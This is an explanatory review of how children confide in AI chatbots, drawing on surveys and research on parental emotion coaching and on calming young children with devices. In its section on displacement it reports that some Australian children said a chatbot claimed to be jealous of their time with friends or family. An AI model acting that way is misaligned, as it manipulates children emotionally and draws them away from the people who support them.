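# Children who confide in AI chatbots: risks to their emotional development

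## Which children confide in chatbots, and about what

Children quickly took up AI chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly for schoolwork and amusement, but many also tell them about the quarrels, worries and secrets they would usually share with parents and friends. A 15-year-old in Round Rock, Texas, told the American radio network NPR that he was so scared of failing one of his first chemistry tests that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. He said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he and his friends use chatbots when they are stressed or anxious, as well as for homework.

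He wanted reassurance, which parents have long given. Children learn to manage their feelings largely through such exchanges, so it matters whether a chatbot adds to that learning or replaces it. "Children" here means everyone under 18, though most of the direct evidence concerns ages 10 to 17.

### Companions and assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot marketed as a friend, a partner or a source of emotional support; Character.AI is the best known. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot marketed for tasks and information. Children confide in both kinds, regardless of how they are marketed.

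The most detailed evidence comes from Australia. For *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, between 2 February and 4 March 2026. Of these children, 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. Half of the assistant users had used an assistant for something personal or social, such as asking for advice about their health or simply hanging out. Companion users were more likely to role-play, flirt or chat about their interests, and assistant users were more likely to ask for advice. The two groups were about equally likely to talk about feelings or challenges in their lives, with 23% of companion users having done so with a companion and 20% of assistant users with an assistant.

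Because assistants have so many more users, nearly all the confiding happens there. Simple arithmetic on these percentages gives about 300 children in the sample who had talked to an assistant about their feelings, against a few dozen at most who had done so with a companion. A parent who worries only about companion apps is therefore watching the smaller door. Parents also know less about what goes on behind it: 85% of those whose child had used an assistant were aware of the fact, but only 43% of those whose child had used a companion. (Being aware of the app is of course some way short of being aware of the conversation.)

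The survey drew its participants from an online panel of people who had agreed to receive survey invitations, and it reached each child through a parent. Quotas and weights aligned the sample with the population on age, gender, region and several other characteristics, but they cannot correct for other differences between families that join panels and those that do not. The survey also relied on children's own answers, and Herbert and colleagues suspect that some children kept quiet about companion apps out of embarrassment or to hide them from a parent. The figures predate Australia's new codes on age-restricted material, which took effect for AI services days after the fieldwork ended.

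### How many children confide

Of the 1,539 Australian children who had used either sort of chatbot, 22% had chatted with it about feelings or challenges, 20% had asked it for advice about their mental health or wellbeing, and 12% had told it things they had told nobody else. Users made up 79% of the sample, so the 22% is roughly one in six of all the children surveyed. The figures include any child who had ever done these things, so a child who once typed a sentence about a bad day counts the same as one who confides in a chatbot every night.

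Many children start confiding in a chatbot after using it for ordinary tasks, perhaps homework. Among children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal matters, 9% did so the first time they used it, 34% after using it a few times and 35% only after using it many times.

Surveys elsewhere give different figures because they counted different things. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is almost a third of all the children in the sample, nearly double the Australian share. Much of this use is occasional: 13% of the AI users did it weekly or more often, and 14% less than once a month. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, draws on a representative survey of 1,000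 children aged 9 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 23% of chatbot users sought advice, on anything from what to wear to mental health. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries during 2025, using samples drawn through schools. It asked only about the past month, when 15% had used generative AI (the technology behind these chatbots) for advice on health and fitness, or to share worries and get support.

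| Source | Children | What counted | Share of users | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17, 2026 | Ever chatted about feelings or challenges | 22% | about 17% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17, 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% | about 32% |
| Internet Matters | UK, 9–17, 2025 | Ever sought advice, on any subject | 23% | about 15% |
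| EU Kids Online | 17 European countries, 9–16, 2025 | Health advice or sharing worries, past month | not given | 15% |

Estimates vary even more for how many young people use AI while upset. More than half of the middle and high school students surveyed for The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) do so when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. The foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed over 5,500 students, but only in schools and districts already enrolled with it, so the sample does not represent the whole country. A national study covered in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* found that 19.2% of adolescents use chatbots when sad, nervous or stressed. Neither figure measures confiding exactly, because a lonely teenager may open a chatbot for another reason, such as making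 pictures.

Estimates of companion use depend even more on definitions. A widely repeated figure holds that 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion, nine times the Australian 8%. The survey behind it, also by Common Sense Media, counted any chatbot, ChatGPT included, that a teenager had used as a companion, with uses such as role-play, casual chat, practising social situations and disclosing emotions. The Australian researchers counted only products sold as companions. Counting by use would have raised their figure above 40% of all children, since 54% of users reported at least one personal or social use. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) uses an even looser measure, which includes students who only know someone who has had one. A single relationship can therefore be counted many times.

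These findings depend on what children are willing to tell researchers. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Aura, a company that sells a parental monitoring app, instead analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025. A language model sorted each day's messages into themes, and the team checked its sorting against records that people had labelled by hand. Over the period, 12% of these users sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness, 8% sought it for anger or frustration, and 25% talked to the app as they would to a friend. These uses accounted for about 3%, 1% and 6% of days of use, while 62% of days involved using the chatbot as a tool. Children typed more on days when they sought emotional support than on days when they used the chatbot only as a tool. Here too,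 although ChatGPT is sold as an assistant, more than 250 children used it for comfort and more than 450 as a friend.

Confiding is a minority use on any given day, but children do more of it than its share of days suggests. The logs probably miss some of it because they cover phones and tablets but not laptops, and they leave out chatbots built into other apps, such as Snapchat's My AI. Every child in the logs also had a parent who had paid for monitoring software, and the typical user appeared on only four days.

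### Which children confide most, and what draws them

In Australia, age made little difference. Among users aged 10 to 12, 22% had chatted about their feelings, compared with 23% of those aged 16 and 17. In the American survey, the share rose from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. It is hard to say which pattern is more typical, but in both countries some children under 13 confide in chatbots, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

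Difficulty in a child's life makes a larger difference. Among Australian users with a diagnosed mental health condition, 39% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice and 35% had talked to it about their feelings, compared with 18% and 20% of users without any disability. Children with other disabilities and diagnoses, including neurodivergence, also confided more than average. Among teenagers who described themselves as gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, 37% had talked about their feelings and 29% had shared secrets, compared with 21% and 10% of heterosexual teenagers. Only 86 users were in the sexually diverse group, so these last figures are rough. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some of these teenagers are looking for company they lack offline.

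In the Common Sense Media survey, AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time were also more likely to have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (45%) than those who hardly ever or never felt lonely (31%). In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who turned to AI in distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students are more likely to turn to it.

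Children most often say they confide in chatbots to avoid being watched or judged. Among Australian users, 12% wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing, 10% wanted to talk without being judged, 7% found real people hard to talk to, and 6% had nobody else. In Britain, 12% of child chatbot users told Internet Matters that they talk to chatbots because they have no one else to speak to. The share was 23% among children the charity classed as vulnerable, meaning those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. Half of the vulnerable users said that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a friend. Having no one to talk to is a more common reason among older children and young adults. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of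 these, 65% did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

Much of what children tell chatbots is unremarkable. *Students' AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (Coffey, 2025) describes what middle and high school students told a chat system that schools had adopted to support them. Their largest worry, ahead of bullying, loneliness and social media, was how to balance everything they had to do, and they took it to the chat system instead of the adults around them.

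### Children under ten

Very little is known about younger children. The Australian survey starts at age 10, and the British, European and American ones at 9. In families that use Aura's monitoring app, about 10% of children aged 8 and 9 and about 20% of those aged 10 to 12 use chatbot apps on their devices. What the youngest say to chatbots is largely unknown. The keystroke study had 98 users recorded as under 10, including eight recorded as one year old, and Maheux and colleagues acknowledge that some parents must have mistyped a birth date or shared the device. They found that users under 12 engaged in role-play, some of it romantic or sexual, on a larger share of their days than older teenagers did, and used chatbots for tasks on a smaller share.

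These counts leave out talking toys. The logs cover phones and tablets, and the Australian study excluded even home assistants such as Alexa. Children too young to type can confide in a chatbot only by voice, so there are no figures on confiding for the age group that relies most on adults for comfort.

### What a chatbot might add or take away

Three terms from developmental psychology help explain why confiding in a chatbot could affect a child's development. *Emotion regulation* means changing how strong an emotion is, how long it lasts or how it shows. A boy who goes for a run to settle his nerves before a test is regulating an emotion. *Self-regulation* is the wider ability to control one's feelings, attention and behaviour without outside help. Children start out with little of it and develop it gradually through *co-regulation*, in which another person calms the child, as when a father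 picks up a screaming toddler or a mother listens to her child talk about a chemistry test.

Children can go to a chatbot for the same support they would seek from a person, and there are two rival hypotheses about the effects. The first is that the chatbot supports what parents do. It is available at midnight, it helps a child put a worry into words, and it may leave the child better prepared to talk to people. Some of the evidence fits this hypothesis. In the keystroke logs, 15% of users had asked for help with a real conversation, such as one with a friend or a parent. When Common Sense Media asked American children aged 9 to 17 whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and just 5% a chatbot. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, though, only 39% had ever received information from a chatbot about where to find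 mental health support.

The rival hypothesis is displacement, the loss of an activity or relationship because something else takes its time or its function. Under this hypothesis, a child whom a chatbot has soothed after a quarrel has less reason to go to a parent. The parent never hears about the quarrel, and both lose an occasion on which the child might have learned something. Some evidence supports this hypothesis too. In Britain, 15% of children who had used chatbots would rather talk to one than to a real person, and 3% of Australian users reported that a chatbot had claimed to be jealous of the time they spent with friends or family.

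The two hypotheses differ on what the child would have done without the chatbot. Twelve per cent of Australian users had told a chatbot a secret, but teenagers kept secrets from their parents long before chatbots, and those who would otherwise have written the secret in a diary are not confiding any less in a parent. A chatbot also displaces little if nobody was listening to the child. In the Surgo Health study, young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI for their mental health. For them, using a chatbot may be better than telling no one, but they may also stop looking for help there. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* warns that these systems often serve as "endpoints rather than pathways" to caring adults and professionals.

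## How parents teach children to manage their feelings

Whether a chatbot adds to parents' work or replaces it depends on what that work is, which changes a great deal as a child grows. A newborn can do little about her own distress beyond sucking or looking away, so an adult does nearly all the calming. A sixteen-year-old does most of it herself and turns to her friends for much of the rest. In the years between, parents and others teach children what feelings mean and what to do about them, a process psychologists call *emotion socialization*. Most of this teaching happens when somebody is upset, and very little of it looks like a lesson.

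### How control passes to the child

Babies connect their caregivers with relief very early. Some one-month-olds quieten at the sight or sound of a caregiver, before anyone has picked them up, and at four or five months babies cry harder if their mother does not lift them as they expect. When researchers asked mothers to look at their babies with a blank face, the babies turned away, became more upset and fell back on sucking their thumbs. Babies whose mothers were moderately lively when playing peekaboo smiled more than babies whose mothers were very lively or very subdued. Drawing on studies like these, *Parental Socialization of Emotion* (Eisenberg, Cumberland and Spinrad, 1998) describes a responsive parent as one who keeps a baby's excitement or distress at a level the baby can cope with, and who slows down when the baby looks away.

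Parents hold back a little once the child can do something for herself. In a study of two-year-olds, children whose mothers responded calmly to their fears, or waited a moment before stepping in, were less fearful in other situations. Sad children needed tenderness instead. Judging when to wait is difficult, and some parents expect too much of the child. An experiment with 18-month-olds found raised cortisol, a stress hormone, only in toddlers who were both timid by temperament and insecurely attached to their mothers. Those mothers tended to push a wary child towards the thing that frightened her.

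Once children can talk, parents can help them with how they think about an event as well as how they feel. They suggest taking a deep breath or offer another way of seeing what happened. In one experiment, children received a disappointing prize while a parent was present. They showed less anger and sadness when the parent recast the prize as something better (the socks could become puppets) or drew their attention elsewhere. Morris, Silk and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of the Family Context in the Development of Emotion Regulation*, count both as strategies that children can later use alone. A parent who hands over a phone is also drawing the child's attention elsewhere, but it is less clear what the child can learn from that to use next time.

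As children become adolescents, they rely less on their parents and more on their friends. Eighth graders, who are about 13 or 14, expect less support from their mothers when angry or sad than younger children or older teenagers do. Morris and colleagues suggest that teenagers who still depend heavily on parents to manage their feelings may be prone to depression and anxiety, and that those who refuse all guidance may be prone to behaviour problems. Parents therefore have to stay available while letting teenagers manage more of their feelings themselves. Morris and colleagues also stress that little is known about parents' role at this age.

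### How the teaching works

Eisenberg and colleagues distinguish three things parents do that shape a child's emotional life: they react to the child's feelings, talk about feelings, and show their own. Arousal, or how worked up the child is, connects the three. Children learn best from their parents' messages when they are somewhat stirred up but still able to think, and take in little when they are extremely upset. Comforting an upset child therefore makes her feel better and calms her enough to learn.

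Punishing a child for crying or sulking adds fear of the parent to the original feeling. Children who are often punished for this may learn to hide their feelings without learning to reduce them. In one study of elementary-school boys, those whose mothers stressed controlling sadness and anxiety showed more distress than other boys during an upsetting film, as measured by their facial expressions, heart rates and skin conductance. But when asked how they felt, these boys reported little distress.

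Children learn words for feelings by talking with their parents. Preschoolers whose mothers name feelings while telling a story, or ask about feelings when recalling past events with them, tend to understand emotions better, according to research reviewed in *Thai and American mothers socialize preschoolers’ emotional development differently* (2023).

Morris and colleagues looked beyond how parents treat the child to the whole household. In their model, children learn from what they observe, from their parents' deliberate practices and from the family's emotional climate, which includes how predictable home is, how secure the child feels and how the adults treat each other. A child can learn a lot from her parents' quarrels even when nobody is speaking to her. The climate also affects *effortful control*, a child's ability to hold back a first impulse and do something else instead. Children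 who described their mothers as hostile had less of it, according to their parents.

*Emotion coaching* is the deliberate practice that has attracted the most attention. The psychologists John Gottman, Lynn Katz and Carole Hooven introduced the idea in the 1990s after interviewing parents about their own and their children's sadness and anger. Some parents treated a child's bad mood as something to get past quickly, while others coached the child through it. *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Cultural Appropriateness* (2022), a study of a coaching programme in Germany, Turkey, Iran and China, lists five steps. The parent notices the feeling, sees it as a chance to get closer to the child and teach her, helps her name it, empathises and shows her that it makes sense, and then guides her in managing it and solving the problem while setting limits on her behaviour.

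Gottman's team followed the families from when the children were 4 or 5 until they were about 8. Children of coaching parents had better physiological regulation, measured by how the nervous system adjusts the heartbeat. Those children later needed less help from their parents to calm down, and children who could calm themselves got on better with their peers. Parents' praise and enthusiasm, scored separately, predicted neither the children's regulation nor how they got on with peers, but parents' mockery and criticism predicted trouble. The sample was small, and the links between coaching and how the children turned out were clearer in the full statistical model than in simple correlations. The study is therefore better evidence for how coaching might work than for how large its effects are.

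### What questionnaires measure

Researchers can rarely watch how parents respond to upset children at home, so most rely on a questionnaire, the Coping with Children's Negative Emotions Scale. It describes 12 situations and asks parents how likely they would be to react in each of six ways, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). *Caregivers' Responses to Children's Negative Emotions* (Fernandes, Santos and colleagues, 2022) defines the six reactions. *Patterns of Parental Reactions to Their Children's Negative Emotions* (Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses a Portuguese version with a seventh, ignoring. In one of the situations, a child is nervous about appearing in a recital, and the invented replies below show how each reaction might sound.

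| Reaction | Type | What the parent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive encouragement | Supportive | Encourages the child to show the feeling | "It's fine to be scared. Tell me about it." |
| Emotion-focused | Supportive | Tries to make the child feel better | "Come and sit with me for a bit." |
| Problem-focused | Supportive | Helps with whatever causes the feeling | "Shall we play it through once more?" |
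| Minimizing | Unsupportive | Treats the problem or the feeling as trivial | "You're making a fuss about nothing." |
| Punitive | Unsupportive | Threatens or punishes | "Stop crying or we're going home." |
| Distress | Unsupportive | Becomes upset as well | "I can't bear it when you get like this." |
| Ignoring | Unsupportive | Carries on as if nothing had happened | (Looks for the car keys.) |

Parents' answers show what they believe or would like to believe they do, and few will readily report punishing a frightened child. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, mothers also answered the distress items so inconsistently that the researchers dropped the scale.

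Not every family shares the judgment implied by the labels "supportive" and "unsupportive". Eisenberg and colleagues point out that some parents think children should keep negative feelings to themselves, and that some families or cultures accept sadness but not anger. Many Chinese families value concealing feelings for the sake of relationships, and hiding them may do less harm where others expect it. For *Connections between Parental Emotion Socialization and Internalizing Problems in Adolescents*, Guo, Jiao and Wang (2024) surveyed 1,078 pupils aged 12 to 16 in the Chinese city of Xinxiang. Pupils who reported more dismissive or punishing parents also reported more depression and anxiety, partly because they hid their feelings more. Those with supportive parents reported less, partly because they were more willing to rethink what had upset them. The usual pattern therefore held in a culture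 where one might expect it to be weaker. However, this was a single survey, and unhappy teenagers may remember their parents as harsher than they were.

### A nine-year-old left out by a friend

Suppose a nine-year-old girl comes home from school and goes to her room without a word. At lunch, her best friend told her there was no space at the table, then made space for someone else. Her father doesn't know what happened and has noticed only that she walked past the biscuits without taking one.

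A father knocks on his daughter's door and says, "You've gone very quiet. Did something happen today?" She says no. He tells her he will be in the kitchen and leaves the door open. She learns that other people can notice her feelings and take an interest in them, and that she can choose when to talk.

Ten minutes later her little brother picks up her pencil case and she shoves him. Her father shouts at her. Then he says, more quietly, "You can be as angry as you like. You can't push him." His words teach her to separate a feeling from what she does about it. But his shouting also showed her an adult acting on anger, and he will have to come back to that.

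She starts to cry and tells her father what happened at the lunch table. "That sounds lonely," he says, "as well as making you cross." Until then she had thought she was only angry. The new word is useful because it suggests that she needs company, whereas anger alone might just have made her want to get even.

When a girl tells her father that she is hurt, he can say, "I'd have been hurt too," and then stay quiet for a minute or two. She learns that her feeling makes sense and that she can stand it. If he told her instead that she would forget all about it by Friday, he may well be right, but she might learn to keep the next hurt to herself.

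Then the girl says that her friend hates her and that she will never speak to her again. Her father acknowledges that she is hurt but doesn't agree that her friend hates her. "It felt as if she didn't want you there," he says. "Do we know why she did it?" They don't, but his question encourages what psychologists call *reappraisal*, changing a feeling by thinking again about what caused it. He asks what she could do tomorrow, and she suggests asking her friend what happened or sitting with a girl from her swimming class. He resists the urge to call the friend's mother, which would solve the problem faster but give his daughter less practice at solving it herself.

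At bedtime a father tells his daughter, "I shouted at you earlier. I was worried about your brother and I lost my temper. I'm sorry." She has watched an adult get angry, calm down and put things right, which she would not have seen if he had stayed calm throughout. The following evening he asks how lunch went. She learns that he remembered, and they both find out whether their plan for it worked.

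The father might learn on Saturday that his daughter had spent the week passing on her friend's secrets. If he had told her on the first day that the friend was horrible and that she was better off without her, he would have sounded supportive, but he would have taught her to blame someone else for a quarrel she had helped to start. Because he sympathised with her hurt and questioned her conclusion, he can now bring up the secrets without taking back anything he said.

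Parents are often less sympathetic when they think a child has no good reason to be upset. Bailes, Ennis and colleagues (2023), in *Parents' emotion socialization behaviors*, surveyed 234 parents of children aged 3 to 5, most of them white, married and well educated. The parents reported more anger and frustration at feelings they considered unjustified, and the angrier they were in those cases, the more likely they were to walk away or tell the child to stop. Parents who felt sad or guilty tended to hold the child and acknowledge the feeling, whether or not they considered it justified. Bailes and colleagues think that holding a child and acknowledging a feeling helps the child work through it, while telling the child to stop only ends the display of it.

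Unlimited encouragement has its own problems, however. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers did best socially when their parents moderately encouraged them to express negative feelings. Children whose parents encouraged this more strongly did only slightly worse, and later studies of older children mostly did not replicate the result. In another study, American and Japanese 4- and 5-year-olds whose mothers were more open to emotional expression described more anger and aggression when asked about imaginary conflicts. This evidence is thin, but it fits the coaching theory, in which accepting a child's feelings is one step and parents also set limits on behaviour.

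### How much difference parents make

The correlations between parents' reactions and children's difficulties are modest. Pereira and colleagues studied 80 caregivers of children aged 3 to 13 at a psychiatric clinic in Lisbon. The four unsupportive reactions correlated with aggressive and disruptive behaviour at between 0.26 and 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that each reaction is associated with about 7% to 14% of the variation in children's behaviour. Among 136 children aged 2 to 6, Fernandes and colleagues found weaker links, at most 0.27, between punishing or minimizing reactions and poor self-control. In the Lisbon study, the same adult described both the parenting and the child, which tends to inflate correlations because a gloomy parent may rate both poorly. The preschool study partly avoided this problem by also asking teachers, whose ratings showed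 links in the same direction.

Supportive reactions showed no clear relation to children's difficulties in either study. Eisenberg and colleagues found the same imbalance in 1998. Comforting and encouragement were linked to better coping and social skills among preschoolers, but the link had largely disappeared by elementary school. Avoiding harm may matter more than active support, in which case a listener who never scolds or belittles already offers a child something of value. Or the measure may be flawed, because comfort that suits a four-year-old can be wrong for a ten-year-old, and parents give more of it to children who are struggling. When Pereira and colleagues looked at whole patterns of response instead of single reactions, children of consistently supportive parents were better adjusted, and children whose parents reacted inconsistently were the worst off.

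How well parents manage their own feelings seems to matter separately from what they say to their children. Freeman, Staples and colleagues (2025), in *Parent emotion regulation difficulties*, surveyed 214 British and American caregivers of children aged 2 to 5. Parents who managed their own feelings well had children with better emotion regulation, as did parents who accepted their children's feelings, and each link remained after accounting for the other. This is consistent with children learning partly by watching their parents.

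These studies measured parent and child at one moment, so the influence could run from child to parent, and some of it clearly does. In a study of children aged 1 to 3, mothers who gave more reassurance and cuddles had children who were more upset by a frustrating task. The link disappeared when the analysis accounted for the children's ages and how easily they became distressed. Children who are easily upset get more comfort because they need more. Freeman and colleagues describe Dutch research that followed families over time and found influence in both directions. Mothers' difficulties in managing their own feelings predicted later problems in their children, and children's problems at age 1 predicted their mothers' difficulties six months later.

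Genes also make the effects of parenting harder to measure, because a hot-tempered parent may pass on both a temper and a habit of shouting. *Determinants of Parental Emotion Socialization Behaviors* (Severinsen, Ystrom and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that attribute between 23% and 40% of the variation in parenting to children's genes, because children's inherited traits affect how their parents treat them. Adoption studies help separate the effects of genes from those of parenting, since adoptive parents are not genetically related to the child. One such study found that adoptive parents were more hostile toward children prone to strong negative emotion, but no less warm.

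How parents respond to a child's feelings seems to depend less on the child than on the parent. In a survey of 4,207 Norwegian parents of children aged 3 to 13, Severinsen and colleagues found that the best predictors of parents' responses were whether the parent was a mother or a father and how the parent remembered being treated as a child. How easily the child got upset had no separate effect. All the predictors together explained less than 30% of the differences between parents. Temperament may matter more for how parents' reactions affect the child. Morris and colleagues argue that easily upset children have the most to gain from good coaching and the most to lose from criticism.

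Trials of parent programmes offer a better test of cause, because researchers randomly assign parents to take a course or not, so the children's genes and temperaments should be much the same in both groups. The most studied course is Tuning in to Kids, which Sophie Havighurst and colleagues developed in Australia. Parents usually attend six weekly two-hour group sessions without their children, where they learn to notice, name and accept their children's feelings.

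Zahl-Olsen, Severinsen and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, combined 33 studies of such courses, 20 of them reports of randomized trials. They found small to medium effects on children's anxiety and low mood, children's disruptive behaviour, and parents' mental health and responses to feelings. By the usual definitions of small and medium effects, the average child whose parents took a course would be doing better than about 58% to 69% of children whose parents did not. An earlier meta-analysis of 15 randomized trials also concluded that the courses improve young children's emotional skills. The courses also seem to work online. *The Tuning in to Kids parenting program delivered online improves emotion socialization* (2024) reports better responses from parents and better behaviour from children in the first randomized trial of the online version.

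A serious weakness of these results is that parents knew whether they had taken a course and, in most studies, also rated the outcome. Zahl-Olsen and colleagues judged all 33 studies to be at serious risk of bias for this reason, then left the criterion out of their overall ratings because it did not distinguish between the studies. No study followed families for more than a year after the course, and most concerned children under 7. The main evidence on older children comes from an adolescent version for parents of 10- to 13-year-olds, and four of the papers on it describe the same trial with 121 families. The research is therefore encouraging for parents of a 15-year-old but offers them little guidance.

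Theofanopoulou, Antle and Slovak (2024) observe in *They Don't Come With a Handbook* that parenting courses take time and money and have difficulty recruiting and keeping parents. The courses also offer no help at the moment a child is upset.

The evidence suggests that how parents respond to children's feelings has some effect, probably small to medium, on how well children learn to manage them, though it is one influence among several. The trials changed parents' behaviour, so they do not show whether a child would learn as much from the same words spoken by someone else.

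### What a good response includes

Most of what the father did for his daughter comes from the coaching steps, and the modelling comes from the wider theories of Eisenberg and Morris. Following up and repairing have less research behind them. They belong with the rest because a child's troubles seldom end with one conversation, and because parents who are sometimes angry themselves can show her how anger ends. A child may look for any of these eight things in a grandmother, a friend or a chatbot as well as in a parent:

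- Noticing: picking up a feeling from the child's face, voice or behaviour, including one she has not mentioned.
- Naming: helping her find the word that fits, which may differ from the one she started with.
- Accepting: treating the feeling as understandable without endorsing everything she concludes from it.
- Setting limits: stopping hurtful behaviour while the feeling is still running high.
- Modelling: having feelings of one's own and handling them where the child can see.
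- Solving: helping her work out what to do, and leaving as much of it to her as she can manage at her age.
- Following up: remembering, asking later what happened, and changing the plan if it failed.
- Repairing after a quarrel: admitting a fault, apologising and making up, so that she learns that a relationship can survive anger.

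## Calming children with devices

Long before chatbots existed, parents calmed children with television, and later with phones and tablets. *Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet et al., 2024) cites a survey in which 65% of parents used mobile devices to keep a child calm in public places. Most research on this habit concerns children under 7, who are younger than the children in the surveys on confiding. The research matters here because it tests a simple form of the worry about displacement, that a child calmed by a device may lose a chance to practise calming herself.

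### Distraction and working through a feeling

Suppose a four-year-old's balloon bursts in a supermarket. Her mother hands her a phone playing a cartoon, and she stops crying within seconds. Peter Reschke, who studies emotional development at Brigham Young University, explains in an advice sheet from the American non-profit Children and Screens that a screen draws an upset child's attention away from whatever upset her and onto something more gripping. When the mother takes the phone back at the checkout, the girl cries again because she wants the phone.

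Reschke says that a screen may only delay a child's distress, and that taking it away makes some children feel worse (*The Costs of Using Devices to Calm Children*, Children and Screens podcast, July 2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *Meltdowns and Media* describes a study in which researchers stopped a toddler's show midway. Tantrums were most likely among children whose parents used media to calm them.

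The mother could instead crouch and say, "You wanted to take it home, and now you can't." The girl cries for a few more minutes while other shoppers look on. Then her mother asks whether they should buy another balloon or go home and draw the one that burst. This takes longer and is more embarrassing, but the girl has heard why she feels bad, found that the feeling fades and had a say in what happens next.

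Some kinds of distraction can help a child learn to calm herself. If a mother asks her upset daughter to help find the yellow lids, the girl can later distract herself by looking for something else to do. She can distract herself with a phone only if someone gives her one. Radesky, whose research is discussed next, suggests teaching preschoolers a colour for each state, such as green for calm and yellow for agitated, and asking what would get them back to green. Children can later ask themselves the same question.

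A parent can show an upset child a cartoon and still talk with them later. A few minutes of watching might even make that talk possible, and Reschke agrees that the lesson can wait until the child is calm. The child misses the lesson when nobody talks with them about the balloon afterwards. The main studies asked parents how often they calmed a child with a device, but not what they did next.

### Studies that followed children over time

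Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues published the best-known study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2022. They recruited 422 parents of children aged 3 to 5 and followed them up at three and six months, finishing before the pandemic. Parents reported how often they used devices for calming and how emotionally reactive their children were. Mostafavi's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*, the university's own account, says that signs of reactivity included sudden changes of mood and greater impulsiveness.

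Boys whose parents used devices more for calming at three months were more reactive at six months, HealthDay (2022) reported. *Mobile device use for calming children*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, adds that girls showed no similar link. The association was also strong in children with high *surgency*, an active, impulsive temperament. Radesky thinks that devices take away chances to learn other ways of calming down, and that this loss matters most for children who already struggle with their feelings. That is plausible, but because the link held for some children and not others, it needs to be replicated in new samples before anyone relies on the pattern.

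Konok and colleagues followed 265 Canadian families for a year from 2020, when the children were about three and a half. Parents rated how often they let their child use media to calm down when the child was upset. The researchers grouped the answers as never or rarely (62%) and regularly or frequently (38%).

Regular calming with devices predicted an anger score 0.304 points higher a year later, on a seven-point scale. If there were no real link, a gap at least that large would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time (p = 0.013). The standard deviation, a measure of how widely children's scores spread around the average, was 1.15 points, so the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average child in the regular group would be angrier than roughly 60% of comparable children in the other group, where 50% would mean no difference.

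Konok and colleagues also give a standardised figure, β = 0.128. It looks smaller because it corresponds to a one-standard-deviation change in device calming, which is only about half the difference between the two groups.

These estimates allow for the child's earlier anger, the parents' stress and income, and the child's total screen time. Each extra hour of daily screen time was associated with a rise of 0.063 points in anger, so regular calming with a device was associated with about the same increase as five extra hours a day. Children in the regular group also scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on effortful control. They were no more impulsive, although impulsiveness and weak control usually go together. Konok and colleagues suggest that devices may affect attention more than behaviour. The impulsivity scale was also the least reliable of the three, so it may have missed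 a difference.

The study took place in an unusual year, since data collection began during a lockdown. Families who dropped out were also more likely to have regularly used devices for calming (52%, compared with 38% of those who stayed), so the study lost some of the children most relevant to its question.

In a newer, longer study, *Evolving media use in early childhood*, Coyne, Maximiano Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 467 families once a year why they gave their child media, starting when the child was about 18 months old. Families' use of media to calm the child rose until the child was about two and a half, then declined. Children whose families used media this way more at the start showed more aggressive and disruptive behaviour at about six and a half (β = 0.19, p = 0.045), but not more anxiety or sadness.

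Giving a child media to keep her busy predicted the same behaviour at least as well (β = 0.23). Lost practice at calming down cannot easily explain that link, because a child who watches a cartoon while her father cooks is usually not upset. The same parents may use media for both purposes, and Coyne and colleagues analysed the two uses in separate models. They also tested 16 links between parents' reasons for giving media and children's later problems, and found two significant results, where chance alone would produce about one at the usual threshold.

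In "Digital pacifiers" (2026), Reschke, Coyne and their colleagues followed hundreds of families as their children grew from age 2 to age 7. On average, parents used media to calm their children less as the children got older. Children whose parents relied on it most at age 2 were more likely at 7 to have trouble stopping media use or to let it disrupt their lives. These findings concern children's relationship with screens and provide little direct evidence of how well they handle anger or sadness.

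### Whether the device or the temper came first

Parents hand phones to children who are hard to calm. If those children are still hard to calm a year later, the phone will appear to be the cause whether or not it had any effect, a problem known as *reverse causation*. *Children aged 3–4 years were more likely to be given mobile devices* reports that, among 368 American children, parents more often used devices for calming when the child had weaker *executive functioning*, the set of skills that includes working memory and planning. Total use of more than an hour a day was not linked to executive functioning. Radesky's team also found that parents gave more media to more reactive preschoolers, according to Children and Screens.

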